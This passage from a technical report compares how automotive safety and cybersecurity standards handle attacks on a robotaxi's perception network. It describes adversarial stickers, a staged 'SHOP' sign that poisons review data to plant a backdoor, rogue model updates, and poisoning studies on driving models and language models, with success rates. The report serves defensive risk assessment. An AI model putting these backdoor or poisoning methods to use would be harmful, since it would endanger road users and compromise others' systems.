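| Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
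| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The sticker example matches three of these rows because the network's weakness is an insufficiency of an AI-based algorithm, the altered sign is part of the surroundings, and the person who altered it is an attacker.

The definition of a triggering condition does not mention intent, so a sticker that an attacker puts on a sign would qualify. Only the scope clause excludes it. The second edition seems unlikely to change this. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and the registered scope still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse.

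### Why learned perception strains the line

In conventional software, a weakness can usually be classed as a security or a safety matter by whether triggering it takes a deliberate act. Suppose a control unit fails to check the length of incoming messages, and an attacker can take it over with a specially built message. Ordinary traffic will almost never contain that message, so safety engineers can leave the flaw to their security colleagues.

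The same weakness in a perception network can be both a SOTIF problem and a security problem. Graffiti on a stop sign may hide the sign from the network, and so may a crafted sticker. A life-size roadside poster of a person may make the taxi brake when nobody is there. The braking is a SOTIF problem if an advertiser put the poster up, and the result of an attack if somebody put it up to stop taxis. The camera images are the same in both cases, so any change to the network that fixes one also fixes the other.

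ISO's introduction to the standard gives a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as an example of a SOTIF cause, and this is the weakness that a sticker exploits. Because a sticker attack needs no access to the vehicle, investigators won't find evidence of a break-in, which is one of the usual signs of an attack.

Research follows the same division as the standards. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, studies of failures in bad weather count as functional testing and do not examine attacks. A manufacturer will probably have to run its own tests to find out whether a detector that works in heavy rain also withstands adversarial stickers.

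### Three stop signs at the same junction

The taxi approaches the junction and fails to detect the stop sign. The table gives three possible reasons.

| What happened to the sign | Standard that owns the cause | What happens if neither team takes it |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry sprayed mud over it | ISO 21448 | Nobody tests the detector on dirty signs, and the maker learns of the problem from vehicles in use, possibly after a crash |
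| A prankster pulled a bin bag over it | ISO 21448, unless the prankster meant to cause harm | Nobody asks how the taxi should know about a stop sign it cannot see |
| An attacker stuck an optimised pattern on it | ISO/SAE 21434 | The SOTIF tests pass because they never include the pattern, and the TARA covers only intrusions into the vehicle's network |

The muddy sign is clearly a SOTIF matter, because mud is an ordinary environmental condition and the detector's performance is insufficient. There is no attacker for the TARA to rate.

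The bin bag over the sign is the case that each team is most likely to leave to the other. A SOTIF engineer may pass it to security because the act was deliberate. A security engineer may reply that nobody touched the taxi and that a human driver could not have read the sign either. The exclusions in ISO 21448 don't fit well, because the prankster is not using the taxi and may not want to hurt anyone. The row on vehicle surroundings fits best, since an overgrown hedge would hide the sign from the taxi in the same way.

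The bag also exposes a different insufficiency from the one the mud exposes. No network can read a sign through a bin bag, so better training would not help. The insufficiency is in the specification, which lets the taxi rely on its camera alone to know where it must stop.

If the person with the bag wants a taxi to crash, the cause falls under ISO/SAE 21434 instead, because the harm is intended. The attack takes a few minutes and needs no skill or special equipment, so it scores 1 point under the attack-potential approach, the same as a layperson copying a proven sticker. It is also more reliable than a sticker against a taxi whose map contains no stop signs. Its main drawback for the attacker is that passers-by and other drivers will notice it.

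The optimised pattern is clearly the security team's responsibility, but the team may not recognise it as a security problem. The table in ISO 21448 refers to attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities", and a neural network that misreads a sign has no software bug and hasn't received a forged message, so a team that looks for vulnerabilities only in code and communications would find nothing to analyse.

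### Average harm and the worst condition within reach

The teams also calculate risk differently. ISO 21448 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and gives "one accident per X km" as a possible acceptance criterion. The SOTIF team is in effect estimating an average over all the conditions that the fleet meets:

*R* = Σ *p*(*c*) × *h*(*c*)

Here *c* is a condition, such as a muddy stop sign in low sun, *p*(*c*) is how often the fleet encounters it per kilometre, and *h*(*c*) is the average harm per encounter. A dangerous condition adds little to *R* if it is rare enough.

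An attacker does not have to wait for a condition to occur. From the set *A* of conditions that the attacker can create, the attacker can choose the one that does the most harm:

*H* = max *h*(*c*), for *c* in *A*

The formula no longer contains the frequency *p*(*c*). The attacker is limited to the set *A*, which may include stickers and bin bags but not fog.

Suppose a certain pattern of dirt on a stop sign always makes the taxi miss the sign, and a taxi encounters this pattern by chance once every 10 million kilometres. The operator has 1,000 taxis that each drive 200 km a day, so the fleet encounters the pattern about once every 50 days. Suppose also that one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, and that somebody then reproduces the pattern on a sign that taxis pass 50 times a day.

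| | Pattern occurs by chance | Pattern placed at one junction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | 1 in 50 days | 50 a day |
| Fleet distance per missed sign | 10 million km | 4,000 km |
| Fleet distance per collision | 1 billion km | 400,000 km |

If the maker's acceptance criterion for such collisions is one per 500 million kilometres, the taxi meets it comfortably in the first column. In the second, it has 1,250 times as many collisions as the criterion allows, with no change to the taxi or its software. The fleet's expected rate is then one collision every two days until someone cleans the sign or the operator stops using the junction.

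Road testing is a poor way to find such conditions. A test fleet would need to drive about 30 million kilometres to have a 95% chance of encountering the dirt pattern at least once. An optimised sticker is even harder to find this way, because its pattern practically never arises by chance. Its *p*(*c*) is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to *R*, however reliably it makes the network err. A taxi can therefore pass a long, properly conducted SOTIF validation and still be easy to attack.

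Average error rates hide the problem in the same way. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in vehicles, for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and probabilities for the AI component. Even if a maker has done this, the rate does not show which signs the network misses. If the fleet passes 200,000 stop signs a day and the network misses the sign at one junction on all 50 passes, those misses add only one in 4,000 to the average error rate.

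The worst case alone is not a usable criterion either. Any vehicle will fail under some reachable condition, so a maker that had to eliminate all such conditions could never release a vehicle. Real attackers also don't look for the worst case, and a prankster will use whatever is at hand. The TARA accounts for this by rating how much effort each attack takes, but it doesn't give a number of attacks per kilometre, so the maker cannot simply include the sticker in the SOTIF average.

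### Turning a threat scenario into a triggering condition

A threat scenario can show the SOTIF team where to look for weaknesses. An analyst adapts it for SOTIF by removing the attacker and keeping the physical condition. For example, the taxi's threat scenario begins with someone putting a printed sticker on a stop sign. Without the attacker, this becomes "a stop sign with a high-contrast patch on its face, seen from 60 to 20 metres in daylight".

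The SOTIF team enters this as a potential triggering condition, the standard's term for a condition that has not yet been shown to set off the reaction. It then tests things that could form a similar patch by chance, such as advertising stickers, graffiti, bird droppings and the shadows of leaves. If one of them makes the system miss the sign, the team confirms the triggering condition and can estimate how often taxis will encounter it. If only the optimised pattern has this effect, the team records the result and refers to the TARA, where the risk remains.

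The test is useful to the security team in both cases. If graffiti also works, an attacker may not need a substitute model or an expert.

### Turning a SOTIF finding into a threat scenario

In the other direction, the security team asks whether a person could create each triggering condition on purpose. It can discard low sun and heavy rain, although an attacker could still wait for them. A condition that someone can create with cheap materials is a ready-made attack, because the safety team has already found that it triggers unsafe behaviour.

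Suppose SOTIF tests show that a strip of reflective tape across a stop sign hides it from the taxi at night. A layperson can buy the tape and apply it within a day, so the remaining obstacle is learning that it works. If the finding is confidential, the attack-potential approach gives 7 points for knowledge of the item and 1 for the window of opportunity, totalling 8. Even if the finding is strictly confidential, the total is only 12. Both totals mean high feasibility, so the risk value for the collision with the cyclist is 5.

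The SOTIF team might have accepted the tape as harmless in practice, because almost nobody sticks reflective tape on a stop sign by accident. The security team cannot use that reason, because an attacker could apply the tape deliberately. The two teams can therefore correctly reach opposite decisions about the same test result.

A list of confirmed triggering conditions is also a list of attacks that work, so the TARA should include the SOTIF file as an asset and consider its confidentiality. The file is harder to protect than an encryption key because suppliers and test contractors may need parts of it.

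Both teams also need to see incident reports from vehicles in use, because the first report of a taxi missing a sign will rarely show whether the cause was dirt, a prank or an attack. If the maker sends each report to only one team, it has to guess whether someone caused the failure on purpose before anyone has investigated.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and errors in AI systems

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. Its scope statement does not mention attacks. A draft ISO circulated in August 2024 describes the document as extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI, and the draft's table of related publications lists no security standard.

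Adversarial inputs fall mainly under robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the specification lists robustness among the safety-related properties of an AI model and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation (training on altered copies of existing images). This makes the engineers who develop and test the network responsible for its sensitivity to small changes, whether or not an attacker causes them.

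The same draft leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, so AI developers work from requirements that somebody else has derived. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the recommended sources for AI safety requirements include the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space (the range of inputs it has to handle), and insufficiencies found during operation. If neither the TARA nor the SOTIF analysis adds altered signs to the input space, the developers may have no formal reason to test the system on them.

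The wording may change. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a new ISO 8800 series. Its scope is the risk from "AI errors". A network that misreads a sign because of a sticker has made an error in the everyday sense, so the scope could include such cases, but it is too early in the project to tell.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the safety case

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), applies to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, including the taxi. It describes how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. It adds connections to cybersecurity to the material in the 2020 technical report it replaced. One clause covers safety-related cybersecurity monitoring, and an annex applies AI safety to automated driving.

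According to PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, manufacturers must include the results of the TARA when they define their criteria for acceptable risk, and must apply ISO/SAE 21434. The security team would then assess the sticker, and the team that writes the safety case would have to take account of the result. PlaxidityX sells security products for meeting these requirements, so manufacturers should check the article's account against the specification.

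Including TARA results in a SOTIF risk criterion is difficult. The criterion may be a number of collisions per kilometre, while the TARA rates the sticker's risk from 1 to 5, and there is no conversion between the two. A maker could instead set a separate condition, for example that no threat scenario with severe safety impact may keep a risk value above 2.

PlaxidityX also proposes comparing security alerts with safety data from the fleet to distinguish a sensor glitch from a targeted attack. This makes sense for forged messages, which leave traces in the vehicle's network, but not for a sticker, which leaves no traces there and doesn't stop the camera from working normally. The comparison could still show that many taxis miss a sign at the same junction, so the operator would know where to send someone to look.

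### UL 4600 and malicious physical acts

Of the three documents, UL 4600 does the most to make attacks part of safety work. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks. It leaves out the details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. Prompts are points that developers must consider in their safety case.

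UL's example of a physical attack is damage to a sensor, which is not quite the same as altering a sign. The sticker fits better under other parts of the scope, which include misleading sensor data and "accidental and malicious physical acts" by people such as pedestrians and other road users. Pavlitska and colleagues add that the standard explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks. Under UL 4600, then, the safety team has to deal with the sticker, the bin bag and the mud in the same safety case. An intrusion into the taxi's network would come mainly under the security plan.

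A maker cannot avoid this by declaring altered signs outside the taxi's operating conditions. UL requires the maker to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In one of its examples, a maker that excludes snow must still show that the vehicle can end its trip safely if snow falls unexpectedly. For altered signs, the maker would have to explain how the taxi stays safe when it encounters a sign that it was never meant to handle and may not detect.

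### Should intent remain the dividing line?

One argument for the present division is that it gives every cause one owner, at least on paper. The two teams also need different skills, because estimating how often signs get dirty has little to do with estimating what an attacker can buy or learn. If SOTIF included attacks, its acceptance criteria would need a frequency for them, which nobody has. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, also treats adversarial inputs as a security matter. It sets cybersecurity specifications for high-risk AI systems and lists adversarial examples alongside data poisoning.

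Pavlitska and colleagues argue that neither a safety analysis nor a security analysis fully covers the failures that result from the limitations of neural networks, which would be a reason to combine the two. The general idea of considering safety and security together is older than current AI standards. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) applies "security-informed safety" to autonomous vehicles, using PAS 11281, a British specification from 2018 for managing security risks that could compromise safety.

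The countermeasures are another reason for security and SOTIF teams to work together. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a presentation from an industry association for secure devices, treats an altered speed-limit sign as a security threat. It recommends robust training and the validation of inputs and outputs. Perception engineers would have to do most of this work, and they may already be doing some of it for SOTIF.

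However, a shared countermeasure may not work equally well against both causes. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish limitations that come from poor data or training, which better data can often correct, from those built into the way neural networks work. They suggest that vulnerability to adversarial patterns may be built in. A network trained on thousands of photographs of graffiti might handle graffiti well and still miss a sign with an optimised sticker. If a single team treated the weakness as resolved after the graffiti tests, the attack would still work.

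It would be better to investigate the weakness once and have the SOTIF and security teams rate it separately. Both teams would use the same record of test results and the physical conditions that hide a sign. The SOTIF team would finish its analysis when the expected rate of harm met the acceptance criterion, and the security team would finish when it had treated the risk of someone deliberately creating the worst of those conditions. Intent would still decide which rating applies to a cause, but unclear intent would no longer keep a weakness out of both analyses.

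A SOTIF team working alone might train the network on dirty signs, and a security team might train it on adversarial patterns, but neither change helps with the bin bag. If the teams compared the three stop signs, they would be more likely to see that the taxi needs a second source of information about where to stop, such as an up-to-date map that marks stop signs.

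## How are poisoned data, tampered models and fleet-wide effects assessed?

An attacker who poisons training data or swaps the model in an update can affect every taxi that runs the network, whereas a sticker on the street affects only taxis that drive past it. To assess poisoning or model swaps, an analyst has to trace the attack path back to earlier actions on computers outside the vehicle and describe harm to a whole fleet. Feasibility is harder to rate because experiments have produced different estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

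### Does the item include the training pipeline?

A training server does not implement a vehicle-level function, so it lies outside the item. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the team models the system's components and interfaces and takes its assets from that model. For the taxi, the team would identify the camera, the perception computer and the software that receives updates. The model would not lead the team to the company that labels the street images, or to the staff who review odd cases that taxis report.

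An analyst can close this gap without changing the item, because the network installed in the taxi is part of the item and its parameters are an asset. The attack path to that asset may start anywhere, just as the sticker's path starts on a home computer. The analyst should list every route by which an outsider could change the installed network, including training data, a supplier's model and the update server. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds another route, the interception of data while vehicles are still collecting it. Each route needs a named owner. Where the maker relies on a supplier's controls, it can record that reliance as a cybersecurity claim and check it later.

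Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, go further and treat training datasets as a separate asset. Their graph connects three assets (sensors, training datasets and a control unit) with functions such as object detection and processes such as the vehicle's decision-making. Probabilities on each link describe how damage spreads, and the measured success rate of the poisoning attack sets the starting value. A team without such probabilities can still use the graph to see which vehicle functions depend on which dataset.

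### The "SHOP" sign

In one hypothetical scenario by Dede and colleagues, an attacker exploits a carmaker's normal process for correcting its model's mistakes. Automated cars send data back to the company, particularly when the model was very uncertain what to do. The attacker shows these cars a sign that is shaped like a stop sign but has the word "SHOP" on it. A car stops, to be safe, and reports an anomaly. A human reviewer sees that it isn't a stop sign and teaches the model not to stop for it. The attacker repeats the trick with other cars to make it more likely that the next model includes the correction. Once the company has sent out the update, a sticker that turns the "T" on a real stop sign into an "H" is enough to cause an accident.

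This attack involves no break-in. The reviewer's label is correct, so a search for mislabelled images would find nothing. A human driver would probably still stop at the altered sign because of its shape, colour and position.

The card for this scenario lists decision-making algorithms and vehicle functions as the affected assets, although the attack depends on the review of anomalies. Dede and colleagues do mention the review under ease of detection, where they say that a robust validation process could easily catch the planted cases, but that after that stage the change could be difficult to find inside the model. Their countermeasures include redundant hardware, which would not help the taxi if both of its networks learned from the same reviewed images. The maker could strengthen the review by investigating when many taxis report the same misspelt sign from one district, and by requiring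 a second check before any correction cancels a stop.

### A rogue model in an over-the-air update

In another scenario, the attacker replaces the finished model instead of altering the training data. The attacker either works for the maker or gets into its back-end server through a known software flaw, a misconfiguration or a spoofed administrator account. The attacker then follows the steps of a legitimate update. The vehicles accept the update request because it comes from a trusted server, and they install a model that, for example, no longer recognises pedestrians.

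The table applies both scenarios to the taxi.

| | "SHOP" sign | Rogue update |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Training data from the fleet's anomaly reports, and through them the installed network | Update server and update file, and through them the installed network |
| Party responsible | The maker, which reviews the reports and trains the network; the road authority can only restore the sign | The maker, and any company that runs its servers |
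| Attack path | Show "SHOP" signs to several taxis, wait for the correction and the update, put an "H" on a real stop sign | Enter the server, upload the model, start the update, let the taxis install it |
| Resulting hazard | The taxi fails to stop where it must | The taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian |
| Cascade effect, according to Dede and colleagues | Medium | High |

Dede and colleagues list 16 countermeasures against the rogue update, such as secure boot, audit logs and a check that software is authentic before installation. All are ordinary IT security measures, and none tests how the new model behaves. An authenticity check stops a forged file, but it would accept a file that an insider got signed, as well as the "SHOP" model, which the maker signs itself.

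A maker could add a behavioural test that runs each new model through a fixed set of driving scenes before any taxi uses it. The test would catch a model that cannot detect pedestrians, but a backdoored model would probably pass because the test scenes would not contain its trigger.

### Why a damage scenario for one taxi understates the harm

A damage scenario in which one cyclist dies gets the top safety rating, severe, so one with a thousand deaths can't be rated any higher. Dede and colleagues use a scale that can reflect how widely an attack spreads. They rate the impact of the rogue update as "High – Crucial" because one central server could affect the entire fleet.

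In the example fleet, 1,000 taxis pass 200,000 stop signs a day, and one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision. The table compares the effects of two attacks over a day when nobody intervenes. In the first, a layperson puts a sticker already proven to work on one sign. In the second, a rogue model misses every stop sign. The rogue model's illustrative attack-potential score is 36 points: 17 for six months' work, 8 for multiple experts, 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for a moderate window of opportunity.

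| | Sticker on one sign | Rogue model in all taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs a day | 50 | 200,000 |
| Collisions a day | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Safety impact | Severe | Severe |
| Risk value, attack-potential approach | 5 | 2 |
| Risk value, attack-vector approach | 2 (physical) | 5 (network) |

The rogue model causes 4,000 times as many collisions, yet the attack-potential approach gives it the lower risk value, below the common threshold of 3 for reducing a risk. The attack-vector approach reverses the order only because it rates remote attacks higher. Neither approach factors in the number of victims.

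A maker could add an impact category for the number of vehicles affected. It could also write a separate damage scenario for the fleet and set a lower threshold for treating it. The operational category captures part of the difference between fleet-wide and local attacks, since an operator that discovers a rogue model has to take every taxi off the road, whereas an altered sign closes only one junction.

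### Simulating the traffic around an attacked vehicle

Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, criticise TARA practice for rating impact only at the vehicle boundary. The team, from Coventry University, Swansea University and the Singapore research agency A*STAR, uses the traffic simulator SUMO to compare the same road with and without an attack. It calculates two ratios:

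- speed ratio = mean speed during the attack / mean speed without it
- flow ratio = vehicles per hour during the attack / vehicles per hour without it

A ratio of at least 0.75 counts as negligible impact, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.25 to 0.50 as major, and anything lower as severe. The team applied this scale to two attacks. In one, an attacker remotely disables vehicles on a four-lane stretch of London's M25 motorway during the afternoon peak, when traffic is 7,167 vehicles an hour. In the other, a hacked roadside transmitter sends connected vehicles false speed limits and later a false lane closure.

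| Attack | Speed ratio | Flow ratio | Rating (speed / flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M25, one lane blocked | 0.97 | 1.00 | Negligible / negligible |
| M25, two lanes blocked | 0.67 | 0.94 | Moderate / negligible |
| M25, three lanes blocked | 0.44 | 0.59 | Major / moderate |
| False messages, 20% of vehicles connected, 1 km | 0.69 | 1.00 | Moderate / negligible |
| False messages, 60% connected, 1 km | 0.58 | 0.93 | Moderate / negligible |
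| False messages, 60% connected, 3 km | 0.79 | 0.96 | Negligible / negligible |

In the M25 results, one disabled vehicle hardly matters because traffic flows around it, but three cut the average speed by more than half. Multiplying the effect of one vehicle by three would therefore underestimate the disruption. The last two rows describe the same attack, but the rating falls from moderate to negligible when the team averages over a longer stretch of road. A TARA that used such ratios would have to set the area in advance.

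In a third simulation, an attacker makes one car brake hard on a busy 70 mph motorway, and six cars behind it crash. Jayaratne and colleagues rate the injuries in each vehicle by how much its speed changes during the collision, and classify them as severe in two vehicles, major in four and moderate in one.

These ratings are probably too high. The first following car hits the stationary one at 92 km/h, and the results list a speed change of 92 km/h for both cars. By the paper's own formula, two cars of equal mass would each change speed by 46 km/h. Halving all the values would make all seven ratings moderate and lower the first following driver's probability of death from 48% to about 1%.

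None of the simulations involves a poisoned model or an attack on thousands of vehicles. The method could handle either, because its input is the vehicles' changed behaviour, however the attacker caused it. For the taxi, the input could be a city street network in which a given share of vehicles ignores stop signs. Jayaratne and colleagues leave complex urban networks to future work. Computing time should not be a major obstacle, since a pair of runs, one with the attack and one without, took about 20 minutes to an hour on one workstation.

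### How much poisoned data does an attack need?

The TARA by Pavlitska and colleagues shows how hard it is to rate poisoning. They list the model update and training pipeline as an asset, but exclude it because the limitations of neural networks do not affect it directly. They then rate poisoning under another asset, the network's behaviour, and give its feasibility as "High: easy injection". That rating depends on who can write to the training data, which they do not examine, having excluded the pipeline.

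An attacker must get enough poisoned data into the training set to change the model. Evidence on how much is enough has grown since 2025, and some of it comes from driving models.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few camera images so that a second network can plan a path. The attack inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four images of some training clips but left the following four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such riders vanish. The planning network, trained only on clean data, then tended to plan to drive on as if the road were clear. At the higher poisoning level, a rider in blue, who was not the chosen trigger, also caused the full failure in 24.6% of cases. The test covered one open-source system and scored planned paths, so it does not give a collision rate.

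Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in a driving model that takes images and text. The trigger combines graffiti on a building with an instruction in another language. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on a control policy that learns by imitation. The attacker adds a small red patch to images correctly labelled "gas" and leaves the labels unchanged, as in the "SHOP" scenario. *CIS-BA* (2025) covers a backdoored object detector whose trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) includes tests of a general image-and-text model at very low poisoning rates.

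| Study and model | Poisoned share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues, driving world model | 2.5% | 70.0% success, against 12.5% without poisoning |
| Same study | 5% | 86.2% success |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues, driving model with text | 2.5% to 10% | 87% to 90% success on average, depending on model size |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, control policy | 2.31% | Almost complete control |
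| *CIS-BA*, object detector | Above 0.9% | Success rate levels off |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification*, general model | 0.1% | No success |

Poisoning a few per cent of the training data was enough for the attacks on these models to work, but a tenth of a per cent was too little in the one case tested. Both driving models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, or better, so a maker that checked only normal performance would not have noticed the attack. Using too much poison can make an attack easier to detect. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports that driving agents drove worse without the trigger as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 40%.

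*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an error-minimising poisoning attack on sign recognition that worked only when the attacker had poisoned the whole training set, and training on altered copies of the images weakened even that. This method differs from the backdoors in the table, so the result does not show that sign recognisers resist backdoors. *FIGhost* (2025) reports backdoors in sign recognition that an attacker can trigger at a chosen time with fluorescent ink on real signs. Training on altered copies is not a reliable defence, since Lazrag and colleagues found that poisoned 3D shapes still misled a classifier after a generative network had produced new training data from them.

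### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

The poisoned share of the training data matters little for language models, so an attack may be feasible even if the attacker can't plant a few per cent of a large company's data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor but 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

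*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for language-model agents, but with a higher threshold. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data.

Nobody has settled whether the success of a poisoning attack on a driving model depends on the share or the number of poisoned clips. Shuai and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so the two rose together and their effects can't be separated. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which concerns robot arms, suggests that the share matters, because in ordinary training the many clean examples tend to outweigh a few poisoned ones.

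The rating for the "SHOP" attack could depend on whether poisoning takes a fixed number of images or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose the taxi's maker trains on 10 million images, and 50 taxis a day pass the planted sign, each adding one image to the data. If 250 images are enough, the attacker has them in five days. If the attack needs 2.5% of the data, the attacker needs 250,000 images, which take almost 14 years to collect.

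The other factors add 4 points in both cases, assuming a layperson with standard equipment, easy access and restricted knowledge of how the maker reviews anomalies. If the next update arrives within a month, the quick version totals 8 points, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5. The slow version totals 23, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. The maker's training practice also affects the result, because if it repeats difficult cases many times, as a team might do to correct a known error, it repeats the attacker's images too.

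All these experiments start with poisoned data already in the training set, so they provide no evidence for "easy injection". How easy injection is depends on where the data come from, so the analyst should rate each source separately. Anyone can contribute to some public datasets or hold up a sign in front of a taxi that is collecting data. Footage that the maker's own staff record on a closed track and label in-house is much harder to poison, because an attacker would need an insider or a break-in.

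## Does starting from a catalogue improve the analysis?

No controlled study appears to have compared vehicle TARAs done with and without ATLAS or ENISA. The closest evidence is a small experiment in air traffic management, where security experts produced better analyses with a catalogue than without one. Studies of vehicle TARAs have measured other things, such as how quickly a language model can draw an attack tree.

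A catalogue could improve a TARA by helping analysts find more relevant threats, agree more closely, spend less effort, or cover more of the attacks that later occur. One improvement does not guarantee the others. A team that copied all 101 ATLAS techniques into its TARA would have a longer list, but many of the entries would be irrelevant to the taxi. Two analysts can also agree on a poor rating, for example if both choose the physical attack vector for the sticker and rate its feasibility as very low.

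### An experiment with air traffic professionals

De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, asked air traffic professionals to do a security risk assessment. Some participants had a catalogue written for air traffic management, some had a general one, and some had none. People without security expertise who used a catalogue found threats and controls of the same quality as those that security experts found without one.

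If this held for vehicles, a perception engineer with ATLAS could do part of a security specialist's work. But members of the group later published fuller results for 15 professionals and judged this comparison inconclusive, because the groups compared were too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

The result for security experts was clearer. Independent assessors graded the threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the four security experts who had a catalogue scored significantly higher than the five who didn't. However, nine people are a weak basis for a general claim, and the assessors agreed only moderately on the grades.

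The experiment also suggests that people use catalogues differently depending on what they already know. Non-experts mostly worried about navigating them, especially the general catalogue, which had 621 threats and about 2,500 pages, compared with 32 threats and 155 pages in the air traffic catalogue. One participant watched neighbours get lost in the general catalogue and return to the same two or three entries. Experts valued a catalogue mainly as a source of shared terms and as a checklist for anything they had forgotten.

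For the taxi, this suggests that experienced analysts could list their own threats first and then check ATLAS for gaps, while newcomers would need a shortlist, such as the techniques left after filtering by platform. The experiment did not test either approach, and its participants analysed a remotely operated control tower rather than a neural network that reads road signs.

### TARA 2.0 and expert judgement

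In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025), Benyahya, Collen and colleagues adapted the standard's procedure for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. They found that six of the seven steps they examined depended on expert opinion. The item in their example is the unit that combines sensor data and determines how a Level 4 public transport vehicle moves.

The team began with a threat library, an automotive template for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. The tool listed 550 threats. The team removed duplicates and threats that existing controls could adequately mitigate, then grouped the rest by asset, which left 40 threat scenarios. It then added privacy threats by hand and consulted Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155, among other sources, when drawing the attack paths.

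The library therefore replaced some of the work of thinking up threats with the work of sorting them. Benyahya and colleagues do not report how long the sorting took, or whether a second team would have kept the same 40 scenarios. Their second filter is also risky because, if a control fails later, the TARA may have no entry for the threat the control was supposed to stop.

The team acknowledges that the template was made for vehicles in general and does not fully cover autonomous driving, so a list of 550 threats could still omit an attack such as a sticker on a stop sign.

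TARA 2.0 adds an "experts' objectivity index" to impact and feasibility to make the role of judgement visible. For each attack path, the experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality, and the index is the average of the four scores. In the example, they scored 1 for peer review because several experts took part, but 0.5 for impartiality because the group included vehicle makers.

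The index measures how confident the experts are, not whether they agree. If one analyst estimates that the expert's sticker takes four weeks and another estimates five, their risk values differ, but both could be sure of their estimates and record the same index.

A catalogue would probably raise the index without making the rating more accurate. Benyahya and colleagues gave GPS spoofing a higher certainty value than a privacy threat because GPS spoofing is better documented. They also recommend prioritizing attack paths with a high index, which could lower the priority of a new and poorly documented attack.

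TARA 2.0 also adds the level of automation to the feasibility rating. One attack in the example rises from medium to high feasibility if the vehicle is Level 5 instead of Level 4, because a person can no longer step in. This makes the rating more specific to automated vehicles, but the improvement comes from the scoring rule, not the threat library.

The comparison with the standard's procedure is qualitative. The team had applied that older procedure to a real Level 4 vehicle and TARA 2.0 to a general reference architecture. Because both the method and the system changed, any extra threats could have come from either. TARA 2.0 also looks for eleven classes of threat instead of six, so it would likely produce a longer list anyway.

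### Ratings taken from an attack catalogue

In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) take risk ratings as well as attacks from CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue, which contains more than 500 general attack patterns. A database links each pattern to one or more of STRIDE's six threat types, so an analyst who has identified a spoofing threat can look up ways to carry it out.

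CAPEC rates many patterns for likelihood, required skill and typical severity. The method scores likelihood and skill as 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high, then adds the two scores to get the feasibility. A total of up to 2 means unlikely, 3 to 6 means possible, and above 6 means likely. A matrix then combines feasibility with CAPEC's severity to give a risk value from 1 to 5.

Marques and colleagues tested the method on two Bluetooth attacks against the headlamp system that ISO/SAE 21434 uses as a worked example. The last column below shows the results if the skill points are reversed.

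| Attack | CAPEC likelihood, skill, severity | Risk value from the method | Risk value in the standard's example | Method with skill points reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signal turns the headlamp off (CAPEC-668) | Low, medium, high | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Flood of messages blocks the automatic high beam (CAPEC-666) | Medium, low, medium | 2 | 2 | 3 |

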